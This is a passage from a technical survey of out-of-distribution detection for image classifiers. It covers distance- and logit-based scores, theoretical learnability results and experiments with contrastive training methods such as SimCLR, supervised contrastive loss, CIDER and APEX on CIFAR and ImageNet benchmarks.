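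A real detector cannot make this choice, because doing so requires the OOD data. The choice also doesn't carry over from one OOD set to another. For one ViT, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD (photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes) worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. A fixed rule for how many directions to keep wouldn't work either, according to *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025). Some models came close to their best FPR@95 with a few directions, while others needed most of them.

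Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with scanned documents. The study used 77 measurements of how a classifier's features change when parts of the network are switched off. On four document types left out of training, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and OOD examples had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99, while the Mahalanobis score on the same measurements had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91. The title is an exaggeration, since even 0.82 is well above chance.

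Balachandran's first result was far worse, an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, because the test mistakenly counted memos as OOD when the classifier had trained on them. The detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data raised the AUROC to 0.911. A very poor result on near OOD data can therefore come from a faulty test rather than from the features or the score.

### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

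The network computes its logits from its features, so inputs with indistinguishable features also get indistinguishable logit scores. Logit scores have two further problems.

Familiar inputs can be ambiguous, like a blurry photo that could show a cat or a dog. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out such photographs, and logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

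The other problem is that OOD inputs can look unambiguous to a classifier. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks make such mistakes too. All the logit scores that Li and colleagues tried on ImageNet networks did about as well as chance at detecting pictures of striped textures as OOD.

They also measured the FPR@95 of 14 ImageNet networks on three OOD sets. With softmax confidence, the average was 66.5%, so about two thirds of OOD images passed as familiar. For the largest network, it was still between 45% and 56%, depending on the OOD set. With other logit scores, the average was also above 60%.

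Better calibration would not fix either problem, because a well-calibrated classifier correctly assigns low confidence to its label for a cluttered desk and can still label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Logit scores still detect novel objects much of the time. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, is that the scores work because familiar features are missing, not because the network recognises anything new.

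A hypothetical bird classifier has one feature each for wings, beaks and feathers. Each feature is 1 if the part is visible and 0 otherwise, and each adds 2 to the logit for "bird". A bird in plain view gets a logit of 6. An airplane has wings but no beak or feathers, so it gets a logit of 2 and the detector flags it. The airplane's engines don't affect this result, because no feature represents them.

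The same mechanism produces predictable errors. If a branch hides all of a bird except its feathers, the image also gets a logit of 2, so the detector raises a false alarm. A photograph of a bird next to an airplane gets a logit of 6, so the detector misses the airplane. A bat-like robot with a beak and glued-on feathers would pass as a bird.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed one prediction of the hypothesis: an attacker can easily raise the highest logit of a novel image. They tested a network trained to recognize 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Without an attack, the highest logit separated those classes from 180 novel ones with an AUROC of 0.83, so missing familiarity can be a useful signal. The signal is weakest for novel classes that closely resemble known ones. Networks tend to misclassify these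 with high confidence, which Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the "familiarity trap".

### Outlier exposure, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies, including outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure on outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection on most OOD sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of images may also be unsure about images it should recognise.

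A classifier with an extra class for "anything else" also depends on the examples it is given for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods rely on disagreement among several plausible networks. Li and colleagues object that adding familiar data leaves fewer plausible networks. With unlimited data the disagreement would vanish, but OOD inputs would still exist. They showed this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary last layer. This fits the bound of Kristiadi and colleagues, which approaches 1 as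 the variance of the weights shrinks.

The objection is weaker against ensembles of whole networks. Even unlimited familiar data determines only what a network should do on familiar inputs, and networks that agree on all of those can still disagree on unfamiliar ones. The last-layer experiment cannot rule this out, because all of its plausible classifiers share one set of features.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks and broader training data help. The largest network they tested was trained on a huge collection of unlabeled internet images, but its linear oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary score was well below the oracle's. Some other networks did very well on ImageNet-OOD because they had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the OOD images come.

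### What familiar data alone can guarantee

The odds that an input $x$ is OOD depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD}) / p(x \mid \text{familiar})$. Modeling the familiar data directly and flagging inputs with low probability density avoids relying on features learned from labels, but familiar data only provides the denominator of this ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates numbers as stranger the farther they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, rates larger numbers as stranger and reaches 0.92, the best possible value. If the OOD inputs had mean −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08 while the perfect model's would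 stay at 0.86, and it is impossible to tell from the familiar data alone which case applies.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved more generally that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. The useful question is then which assumptions are enough for such a guarantee.

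Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this with the tools of learning theory. An algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ labelled familiar examples and chooses a classifier that can assign one of the $K$ classes or reject the input as OOD. At test time, the inputs come from a mixture $D$ of a familiar and an OOD distribution, and $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of a classifier $h$ on that mixture. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

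$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Bigr] \leq \epsilon(n)$$

for every mixture $D$ under consideration, where $\epsilon(n)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough familiar examples the algorithm must come close to the best available classifier, whatever the OOD data turns out to be.

This is impossible if the mixtures are unrestricted. The main obstacle is overlap between the familiar and OOD distributions. Suppose both contain only the same single image, and a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is OOD. The best policy is to accept the image if $\alpha$ is below one half and reject it otherwise. But the training data is the same for every $\alpha$, so the algorithm cannot determine which policy is best.

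Detection can remain impossible even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this under three assumptions about the available classifiers:

- For every input, at least one of them rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs they can accept.
- Their VC dimension is finite. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can split into accepted and rejected ones in every possible way.

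Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet all three. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, so the result shows how much harder learning is without OOD examples.

Fang and colleagues also found an exact condition for fully connected ReLU networks and for detectors that threshold those networks' softmax confidence or energy. If familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images in the format of CIFAR-10, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

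Their positive results are more relevant to practice. If only a limited number of familiar distributions can occur and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier is nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and on every OOD distribution that might come with them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) extended the theory to the usual evaluation measures and again found both impossible cases and practical ones where learning can succeed.

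Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a less pessimistic view by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of examples needed depend on the familiar distribution, instead of requiring one limit for all distributions. A lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable. But detection becomes learnable if a fixed distance $\tau$ always separates the two, or if they don't overlap and the densities on one side are sufficiently smooth.

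Their algorithm for the first case accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the training data could have produced it. With a known gap $\tau$, this simplifies to accepting an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example. This rule never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training data covers more of the space. The rule is a version of the nearest-neighbour score, which Fang and colleagues likewise found to work in the limit for far OOD data on suitably bounded inputs.

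If familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times as long as $\tau$, covering it takes nearly four billion examples. Compressing the inputs into features can reduce this number, but only if the features preserve the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The features of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did not preserve this gap for dogs.

### How far the argument reaches

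The impossibility theorems require a detector to succeed against every OOD distribution in a large collection, including the hardest ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data and benchmarks are more favourable than this worst case. For CIFAR-10, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports high AUROCs for several detectors across various kinds of OOD data. The detectors' scores separate OOD inputs from familiar ones, but they overlap so heavily across the kinds of OOD data that they are of little use for telling which kind an input is.

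A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity, as long as the two are correlated. Doctors use thermometers to check for infection because fever and infection often occur together. The objection of Li and colleagues is strongest where the correlation is known to fail, as with dogs and cats in a network that wasn't trained to distinguish them, and weaker as a criticism of detection in general. The oracle also sets a very high standard, since it was trained on the kind of OOD data that it must detect.

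Their argument also allows that better training could help. The error from indistinguishable features depends on the particular network, and a network that retained more information about each image could avoid it. Contrastive losses are one proposed way to learn such features.

### Why richer features can make a score worse

Richer features add directions that separate OOD inputs from familiar ones, but also directions that only vary among familiar inputs. In the simple model above, suppose a new training method increases the number of directions from 100 to 400 and the squared shift $\Delta$ from 9 to 12. The linear oracle's AUROC rises from 0.983 to 0.993 because the features contain more evidence of novelty, but the Mahalanobis score's AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.62 because the added variation outweighs the added evidence. To keep the Mahalanobis AUROC at 0.67, $\Delta$ would have to rise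 to about 18.

Garrepalli's experiments show part of this pattern in real networks. One of them learned to reconstruct each image from its features as well as to classify it, which forces the features to retain more. On CIFAR-10, the change had these effects on AUROC:

| Detector | Classification only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.905 | 0.983 |
| Highest logit | 0.776 | 0.787 |
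| Local outlier factor | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Isolation forest | 0.593 | 0.491 |

The local outlier factor compares an input's distance to its neighbours with their distances to their own neighbours. An isolation forest measures how few random splits separate an input from the training data. Reconstruction removed most of the oracle's error, but the ordinary scores barely improved. The isolation forest may have become worse, although its results varied too much between choices of known classes to be sure.

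Richer features can also make logit scores worse at detecting novel objects. A network trained on more classes has more features that a novel object might share with a known class. Garrepalli suggests that these shared features can obscure the new ones, which may be why detection was harder with 80 known classes than with six.

How the features are arranged matters as well as what they contain. Garrepalli also trained a network with a triplet loss, an older method related to the contrastive loss, which trains the network to place an image closer to one of its own class than to one of another class. This raised the AUROC of the local outlier factor from 0.44 to 0.66 and that of the isolation forest from 0.59 to 0.68. Both scores depend on distances, which the triplet loss shapes directly. Both still did worse than the ordinary classifier's highest logit, which had an AUROC of 0.78.

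## Experiments with contrastive training on images

The triplet loss in Garrepalli's experiments compares an image with two others at a time, while newer contrastive losses compare it with every other image in a batch. Most experiments on OOD images use one of two such losses, one that ignores class labels and one that relies on them.

### The two losses

Training draws a batch of images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, flipping and changes of colour. The network turns view $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1, so $z_i^\top z_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two views. The instance-based loss treats two views as matching only if they come from the same image. Write $p(i)$ for the partner of view $i$. In the form that Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) give in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, the loss for view $i$ is

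$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_{p(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax over similarities and gives the probability of picking the right partner among all the other views. The network therefore learns to recognise individual images and needs no class labels. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. SimCLR, a widely used training method from 2020, uses this loss.

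The supervised contrastive loss treats all views of the same class as matching. If $P(i)$ is the set of views that match view $i$, and $|P(i)|$ is their number, the loss is

$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i^\top z_a/\tau}}$$

A batch of two cat photos and one truck photo gives six views. In this example, the vectors have two dimensions, so each view is a point on a circle, and the two views of each photo coincide. The first cat is at 0°, the second at 60° and the truck at 180°. The cosines between one view of the first cat and the other views are 1 for its partner, 0.5 for both views of the second cat and −1 for both views of the truck. Dividing by $\tau = 0.5$ and taking exponentials gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, so the five terms in the denominator add up to about 13.1. The instance-based loss is $-\log(7.39/13.1)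 = 0.57$. The supervised loss averages this with $-\log(2.72/13.1) = 1.57$ for each view of the second cat, which gives 1.24.

If the second cat also moves to 0°, the denominator becomes $3 \times 7.39 + 2 \times 0.14 \approx 22.4$, and both losses equal $-\log(7.39/22.4) = 1.11$. The move nearly doubles the instance-based loss but lowers the supervised one, and the averages over all six views change in the same directions. The instance-based loss therefore pushes different cats apart, while the supervised loss pulls them together.

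### Why pushing images apart could help

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the benefit with inputs that have only two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two classes differ only in $x_1$, so a network trained just to classify can discard $x_2$ and give an OOD point with an unusual $x_2$ the same features as a familiar point. A density score on such features had an AUROC of 0.67. Contrastive training also requires the network to distinguish training points of the same class. Two such points with similar values of $x_1$ differ mainly in $x_2$, so the network must keep both coordinates. After contrastive training, the AUROC was 1.00.

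The network in Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs had the same fault, since it kept only what separates cats from vehicles. Contrastive training also discards some information, because it favours properties that differ between images and survive the random alterations. Winkens and colleagues distort colours when they alter the images, so their network might still miss an unfamiliar object that differs from a familiar one mainly in colour.

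### The full experiment

Winkens and colleagues tested contrastive training on photographs with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They made it three times as wide as usual, so it outputs 6,144 features. A small additional network maps these to 128 numbers, and the contrastive loss acts on those numbers instead of on the features.

Training began with 1,000 passes through the familiar images, using only the instance-based loss and no labels. It continued for another 100 passes for CIFAR-10, or 200 for CIFAR-100, with an added classification loss that had 100 times the weight of the contrastive loss.

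The researchers fitted a separate Gaussian to the features of each class and scored an input by its highest log density under any of them. Up to constants, this is the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues with two changes. Each class $c$ has its own covariance $\Sigma_c$, and the researchers subtracted $\log \det \Sigma_c$ from each class's score before taking the maximum, which penalizes classes whose features spread widely.

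The AUROCs below include figures for other methods. The Mahalanobis method used OOD examples for tuning, and outlier exposure used them for training.

| Method | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, house numbers OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.775 | 0.882 | 0.991 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.757 | 0.933 | 0.984 |
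| Contrastive training, Gaussian score | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method roughly matched outlier exposure without training on any outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its AUROC was only 0.012 higher than that of plain softmax confidence. Its FPR@95 was 82%, so a detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept about four in five OOD images. The comparison with other methods also favours the new one somewhat, because its network was larger than those in most earlier work. When Winkens and colleagues reduced the network to the normal width, the three AUROCs fell to 0.742, 0.898 and 0.978.

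### How much the contrastive loss contributes

The second stage of training also used label smoothing, which for CIFAR-10 set the target probability of the correct class to 0.991 instead of 1 and that of each of the other nine classes to 0.001 instead of 0. An ordinary classifier can always lower its loss by raising the correct logit, which spreads out the features. With label smoothing, raising the logit beyond a certain point increases the loss, so the features of each class form a tighter cluster that a Gaussian fits better.

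To separate the two effects, Winkens and colleagues trained the same network with and without each change and obtained these AUROCs:

| Training | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-10 familiar, house numbers OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classification | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| Label smoothing only | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| Contrastive training only | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
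| Both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone did as well as contrastive training alone, although label smoothing adds almost no computation and contrastive training took 1,000 extra passes through the data. Contrastive training raised the AUROC by 0.098 when added to plain classification, but only by 0.021 when added to label smoothing. A comparison with the plain network therefore greatly overstates the importance of the contrastive loss. On the same pair, label smoothing and contrastive training together reduced the FPR@95 from 67% to 40%.

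The simple model of the previous section suggests why contrastive training and label smoothing complement each other. A distance score improves if the features contain more evidence of novelty or vary less for irrelevant reasons. Plausibly, contrastive training adds evidence of novelty and label smoothing reduces the irrelevant variation.

A further measurement supports the idea that plain classification keeps useful information only by accident. Winkens and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting weights and ranked every OOD image against the familiar test images by how unusual it looked. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of an image's rank across runs was 20.7 percentage points after plain classification and 10.6 after training with both changes. So with plain classification, the starting weights considerably affected whether the detector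 caught a given image.

The AUROC on this pair also depended on the temperature, falling from 0.929 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.495, or chance, at $\tau = 0.01$. This may be because the loss at a low temperature is close to zero before the images are well arranged. In the worked batch, with the second cat at 60° and $\tau = 0.01$, the instance-based loss for the first cat is already below $10^{-20}$, so a better arrangement can hardly lower it further.

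### Pickup trucks, buses and cattle

To see which OOD images were hard, Winkens and colleagues trained five classifiers on the familiar (CIFAR-10) and OOD classes together, then took the logarithm of the average probability that the classifiers gave to the familiar classes when shown OOD images. It was −1.93 for leopards, which is a probability of about 15%, and −5.34 for oak trees, or 0.5%.

Contrastive training helped most with the images that were easiest to confuse, raising the AUROC by 18 percentage points for those with a value above −5. Without it, the detector scored some classes, such as leopards, as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images, which gave an AUROC below 0.5.

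Most of the worst remaining errors were on images of vehicles. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks, and the detector accepted pickup trucks, buses and a streetcar as one or the other. It also accepted a picture of cattle as a dog, and rated that picture as more familiar than nearly every real test image, with or without contrastive training.

Contrastive training made some vehicles harder to recognize as unfamiliar. The plain network rated one pickup truck stranger than 49% of the familiar images, while the contrastive network rated it stranger than only 8%. A list of one network's worst errors will always make the other network look better, so a few such cases do not show a general trend. But they do fit the familiarity hypothesis, since richer features give a pickup truck more ways to resemble a truck. It is also debatable whether a classifier with a truck class should reject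 pickup trucks.

### How labels and scores change the ranking

Winkens and colleagues combined an instance-based loss with class labels, so their results do not show the effect of either alone. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) compares three ways of training a ResNet-50: with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), with an instance-based loss without labels, and with the supervised contrastive loss.

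For the instance-based loss they used MoCo, which compares each view with a queue of 4,096 features from earlier batches. A second network computes those features. It uses a slowly moving average of the weights of the network being trained, which keeps the queue consistent during training.

Keshtmand and colleagues then applied two scores to all three networks. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every training example and adds up the bumps at the new input, ignoring class labels. Their Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to each class, as Winkens and colleagues did. Averaged over eight runs, the AUROCs included these:

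| Familiar and OOD data | Score | Cross-entropy | Instance-based | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 0.883 | 0.576 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 0.726 | 0.569 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.746 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Kernel density | 0.950 | 0.574 | 0.962 |
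| CIFAR-10, house numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten digits | Kernel density | 0.939 | 0.462 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten digits | Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.951 |

With kernel density estimation, the instance-based network came last on all 16 pairs of datasets, and cross-entropy came first or tied for first on 11. With the Mahalanobis score, supervised contrastive training beat cross-entropy on 14 of the 16. The instance-based network improved most with the Mahalanobis score and was the best of the three at telling CIFAR-10 photos from handwritten digits, but it remained far behind on near OOD images.

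Even the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. With the Mahalanobis score on house numbers, the instance-based network did better than the cross-entropy network on AUROC (0.908 against 0.891) but worse on FPR@95 (41% against 28%).

The advantage of supervised contrastive training over cross-entropy shrinks when each network uses whichever of the two scores works better for it. The AUROC is then 0.902 for supervised contrastive training against 0.883 for cross-entropy with CIFAR-10 as familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and 0.746 against 0.731 on the reverse pair. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and house numbers as OOD data, supervised contrastive training has the lower AUROC, at 0.828 against 0.858.

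### Counting directions of variation

Keshtmand and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of directions in which the features vary. They computed the singular values of the training features, which measure the strength of variation along each of $D$ perpendicular directions, and scaled them to add up to 1. The spectral decay $\rho$ measures how far the resulting values $s_1, \dots, s_D$ are from being equal:

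$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D} \log \frac{1/D}{s_i}$$

$\rho$ is 0 when four directions have equal strength, and 0.43 when one direction has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. A low value therefore means that the features vary in many directions.

The instance-based network had the lowest $\rho$ on all five training datasets. The supervised contrastive network had a lower $\rho$ than the cross-entropy network on every dataset except CIFAR-100. On those four datasets, it also beat cross-entropy on every OOD set with the Mahalanobis score, but its results on CIFAR-100 were mixed. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that varied features help a score that uses labels to determine which directions matter, and hurt one that treats all directions alike. Their evidence is a correlation over only five datasets, but it agrees with the previous section's argument about irrelevant directions.

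The variety of features does not fully explain these results, because the instance-based network had the most varied features but did worst on near OOD images. So Keshtmand and colleagues also measured how much the features of each class differ from those of the whole dataset. They fitted a Gaussian to each class and to the whole dataset, then added up the Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. On CIFAR-10 the total was 44 for the instance-based network and 194 for the supervised contrastive one, and on CIFAR-100 the totals were 97 and 1,604. When a network is trained without labels, its features barely separate the classes, so a new kind of animal will tend to fall among the known ones. House numbers and handwritten digits differ from the training images in more general ways, which the instance-based features do capture.

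The same measurement showed that OOD images tended to be assigned to the classes whose features most resembled the dataset as a whole. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning*, describe an extreme case in which an ordinary ImageNet classifier assigned 99% of random-noise images to a single class with high probability.

### CSI, SSD, CIDER and later methods

Other groups developed their own contrastive methods. CSI (2020) added strongly altered images, such as rotated ones, and treated them as non-matching even with their own originals. SSD (2021) applied a Mahalanobis score to contrastive features, and SSD+, its version for labelled data, used the supervised loss. CIDER (2022) gave each class a prototype, a reference vector of length 1. Its loss pulled features towards their class's prototype and pushed the prototypes apart. PALM (2024) allowed several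 prototypes per class, to accommodate classes whose images look quite different.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared these methods with their own, APEX, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The first two columns of results are averages over house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes, and the other two are averages over near OOD sets:

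| Method | FPR@95, mostly far | AUROC, mostly far | FPR@95, near | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ordinary training | 84% | 0.746 | 87% | 0.723 |
| CSI | 67% | 0.848 | not given | not given |
| SSD+ | 67% | 0.859 | 82% | 0.778 |
| Nearest neighbours, supervised contrastive features | 60% | 0.861 | 78% | 0.790 |
| CIDER | 47% | 0.872 | 78% | 0.772 |
| PALM | 33% | 0.925 | 66% | 0.798 |
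| APEX | 29% | 0.929 | 63% | 0.810 |

APEX had less than half the FPR@95 of SSD+ on the mostly far sets, but on near OOD images the reduction was smaller, from 82% to 63%. The averages also hide failures on particular sets. On photographs of places, CIDER had an AUROC of 0.736, slightly below the 0.742 of softmax confidence with ordinary training.

APEX addresses a fault that Peng and colleagues found in PALM. With six prototypes for each of the 100 classes, some prototypes of different classes, such as leopards and tigers or roses and tulips, ended up in nearly the same place. APEX gives visually varied classes more prototypes than uniform classes, which removed these collisions and lowered the average FPR@95 from 33.4% to 30.1%. A new scoring rule then lowered it to 29.3%, but this drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, about 1.4 points. APEX also draws on outside data,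 because it chooses the number of prototypes using DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images.

Changing the score can greatly improve detection with existing contrastive features. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores a whole set of test inputs at once. It matches the test features to the training features so that matched features are as close as possible overall. A familiar input matches a few training examples closely, while an OOD input's match is spread over many, so the method uses the entropy of the match as the score. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, this gave an AUROC 14% higher than the nearest-neighbour score. Because the method needs a set of test inputs, the result is not directly comparable with those of detectors that judge each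 image alone.

### Stated confidence

Nearly all of these results concern a detection score that is separate from the classifier's confidence. Winkens and colleagues and Peng and colleagues scored the features of their contrastive networks and included softmax confidence only as a baseline from ordinary training. Keshtmand and colleagues left out softmax confidence, and Feng and colleagues also computed their score from features. An AUROC of 0.929 for the Gaussian score therefore does not measure how confident the classifier is when it labels an OOD image.

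The two-dimensional example gives good reason to expect little change in the classifier's confidence. Contrastive training puts $x_2$ into the features, but the classes still differ only in $x_1$, so the last layer can classify perfectly while giving $x_2$ no weight. If the difference between the two logits is $10x_1$, an input with $x_1 = 0.5$ gets a confidence of 0.993 whatever its value of $x_2$. The density score can then flag OOD points perfectly while the classifier remains as confident on them as on familiar points.

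Among these studies, only the one by Fostiropoulos and Itti used a score of the confidence type. They replaced the last layer with learned prototypes, and to detect OOD inputs they turned the similarities $s_k$ between an input and the prototypes into probabilities and thresholded the highest one. They describe their training loss as purely contrastive. For an input of class $y$, it is

$$\log\Bigl[1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{s_k - s_y}\Bigr] = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

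The right-hand side is the usual cross-entropy loss with similarities in place of logits. The method compares images with prototypes, not with one another, so this loss has no term that pushes two images of cats apart. A second term in the training objective pulls each image towards the prototype of its class. Fostiropoulos and Itti report greater robustness than with other contrastive and prototype methods, but their approach differs too much from the instance-based loss to show how that loss affects softmax confidence.

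### Shortcut features

The two-dimensional example assumes that the network needs both coordinates to tell the training points apart. If a single easily detected property (a "shortcut") is enough, the contrastive loss can become very small before the network has learned anything else.

*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* describes the instance-based loss as a bound on the information that two views share, but the loss does not specify which information. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates a theorem that if all the images compared in the loss share a property, every network that minimises the loss learns features that do not depend on that property, at least in the limit of infinitely many comparisons. For example, if a dataset shows every animal on grass, the grass never helps to tell two photos apart, so the features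 may leave it out. A detector that uses those features could then fail to flag a familiar animal on an unfamiliar background.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, deliberately introduced a shortcut into SimCLR training. They pasted a different random patch into the top left corner of each image, covering a ninth of it. Both views of an image contained its patch, so the patch alone was enough to match them. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the features to measure how much information these contained about the objects. On STL-10, which has ten classes, the patches reduced accuracy from 70% to 10%, which is chance. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 15% to 0.1%, also chance. When they tried to reconstruct images from the SimCLR features, they recovered the patch but little of the rest of the image.

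The patches had little effect on other training methods. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, was about 56% accurate on STL-10 with or without them. Wang and colleagues' new method reached 52% with patches and 50% without. On clean STL-10 images, however, SimCLR was much more accurate than both, so its weakness appears only when a strong shortcut exists.

The patches are an artificial and extreme case, and the experiment did not test OOD detection, but it does show how completely contrastive training can fail to capture the objects in the pictures. A detector based on the resulting features would presumably flag an unusual patch but not an unusual animal. Randomly altering the images can remove some shortcuts. For example, two crops of one photo often have similar colours, and distorting the colours makes that similarity less useful. But this only works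 for shortcuts that the researchers have thought of.

### Collapsed features

The supervised contrastive loss has its own defect, which is that it pulls all images of a class towards the same features. In the worked batch, moving one cat's feature vector onto the other's lowered the loss. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that at the minimum of this loss, all training images of a class share a single feature vector. Cross-entropy training tends towards the same arrangement. In theory, then, the supervised loss retains no more about individual training images than ordinary classification does, and the argument for richer features applies only to the instance-based loss.

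It is less clear whether such class collapse hurts detection. According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), compact and well-separated classes generally make OOD inputs easier to detect, but the features may transfer less well to new data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites work in which nearly collapsed features made OOD inputs harder to separate, and describes a particularly severe form of collapse in networks trained on a single kind of image. Both outcomes are possible because the proofs concern only the training images. A network that maps all cats to one point can map unfamiliar images of dogs to that point or elsewhere.

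Dimensional collapse is a different problem, in which the features of all images occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Jeong and colleagues found it in SimCLR features on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where a few of the 128 directions contained most of the variation. Earlier work attributes this to strong alterations of the views and to training's tendency to find weights that use few dimensions. This is compatible with Keshtmand and colleagues' finding, since instance-based features can vary in more directions than a classifier's features and still leave many unused.

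Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, identified too high a learning rate as another possible cause. If all six views in the worked batch had the same vector, the instance-based loss would be $\log 5 = 1.61$ for each, far above the earlier 0.57. Yet turning one vector by a small angle $\epsilon$ changes its cosine with the others by only about $\epsilon^2/2$, so the gradient is zero and training would leave the vectors where they are. The researchers proved that there are infinitely many points with zero gradient, including some where all the vectors lie along one line.

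They then simulated 50 random points in 50 dimensions with $\tau = 0.1$. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the loss spread the points over many dimensions, but at a rate of 1 they collapsed onto a single line because each step was so large that the points overshot and drifted in a common direction. The researchers also derived a range of learning rates, centred on $\tau/2$, within which the average of the vectors cannot grow in a single step. A rate outside this range does not necessarily cause collapse.

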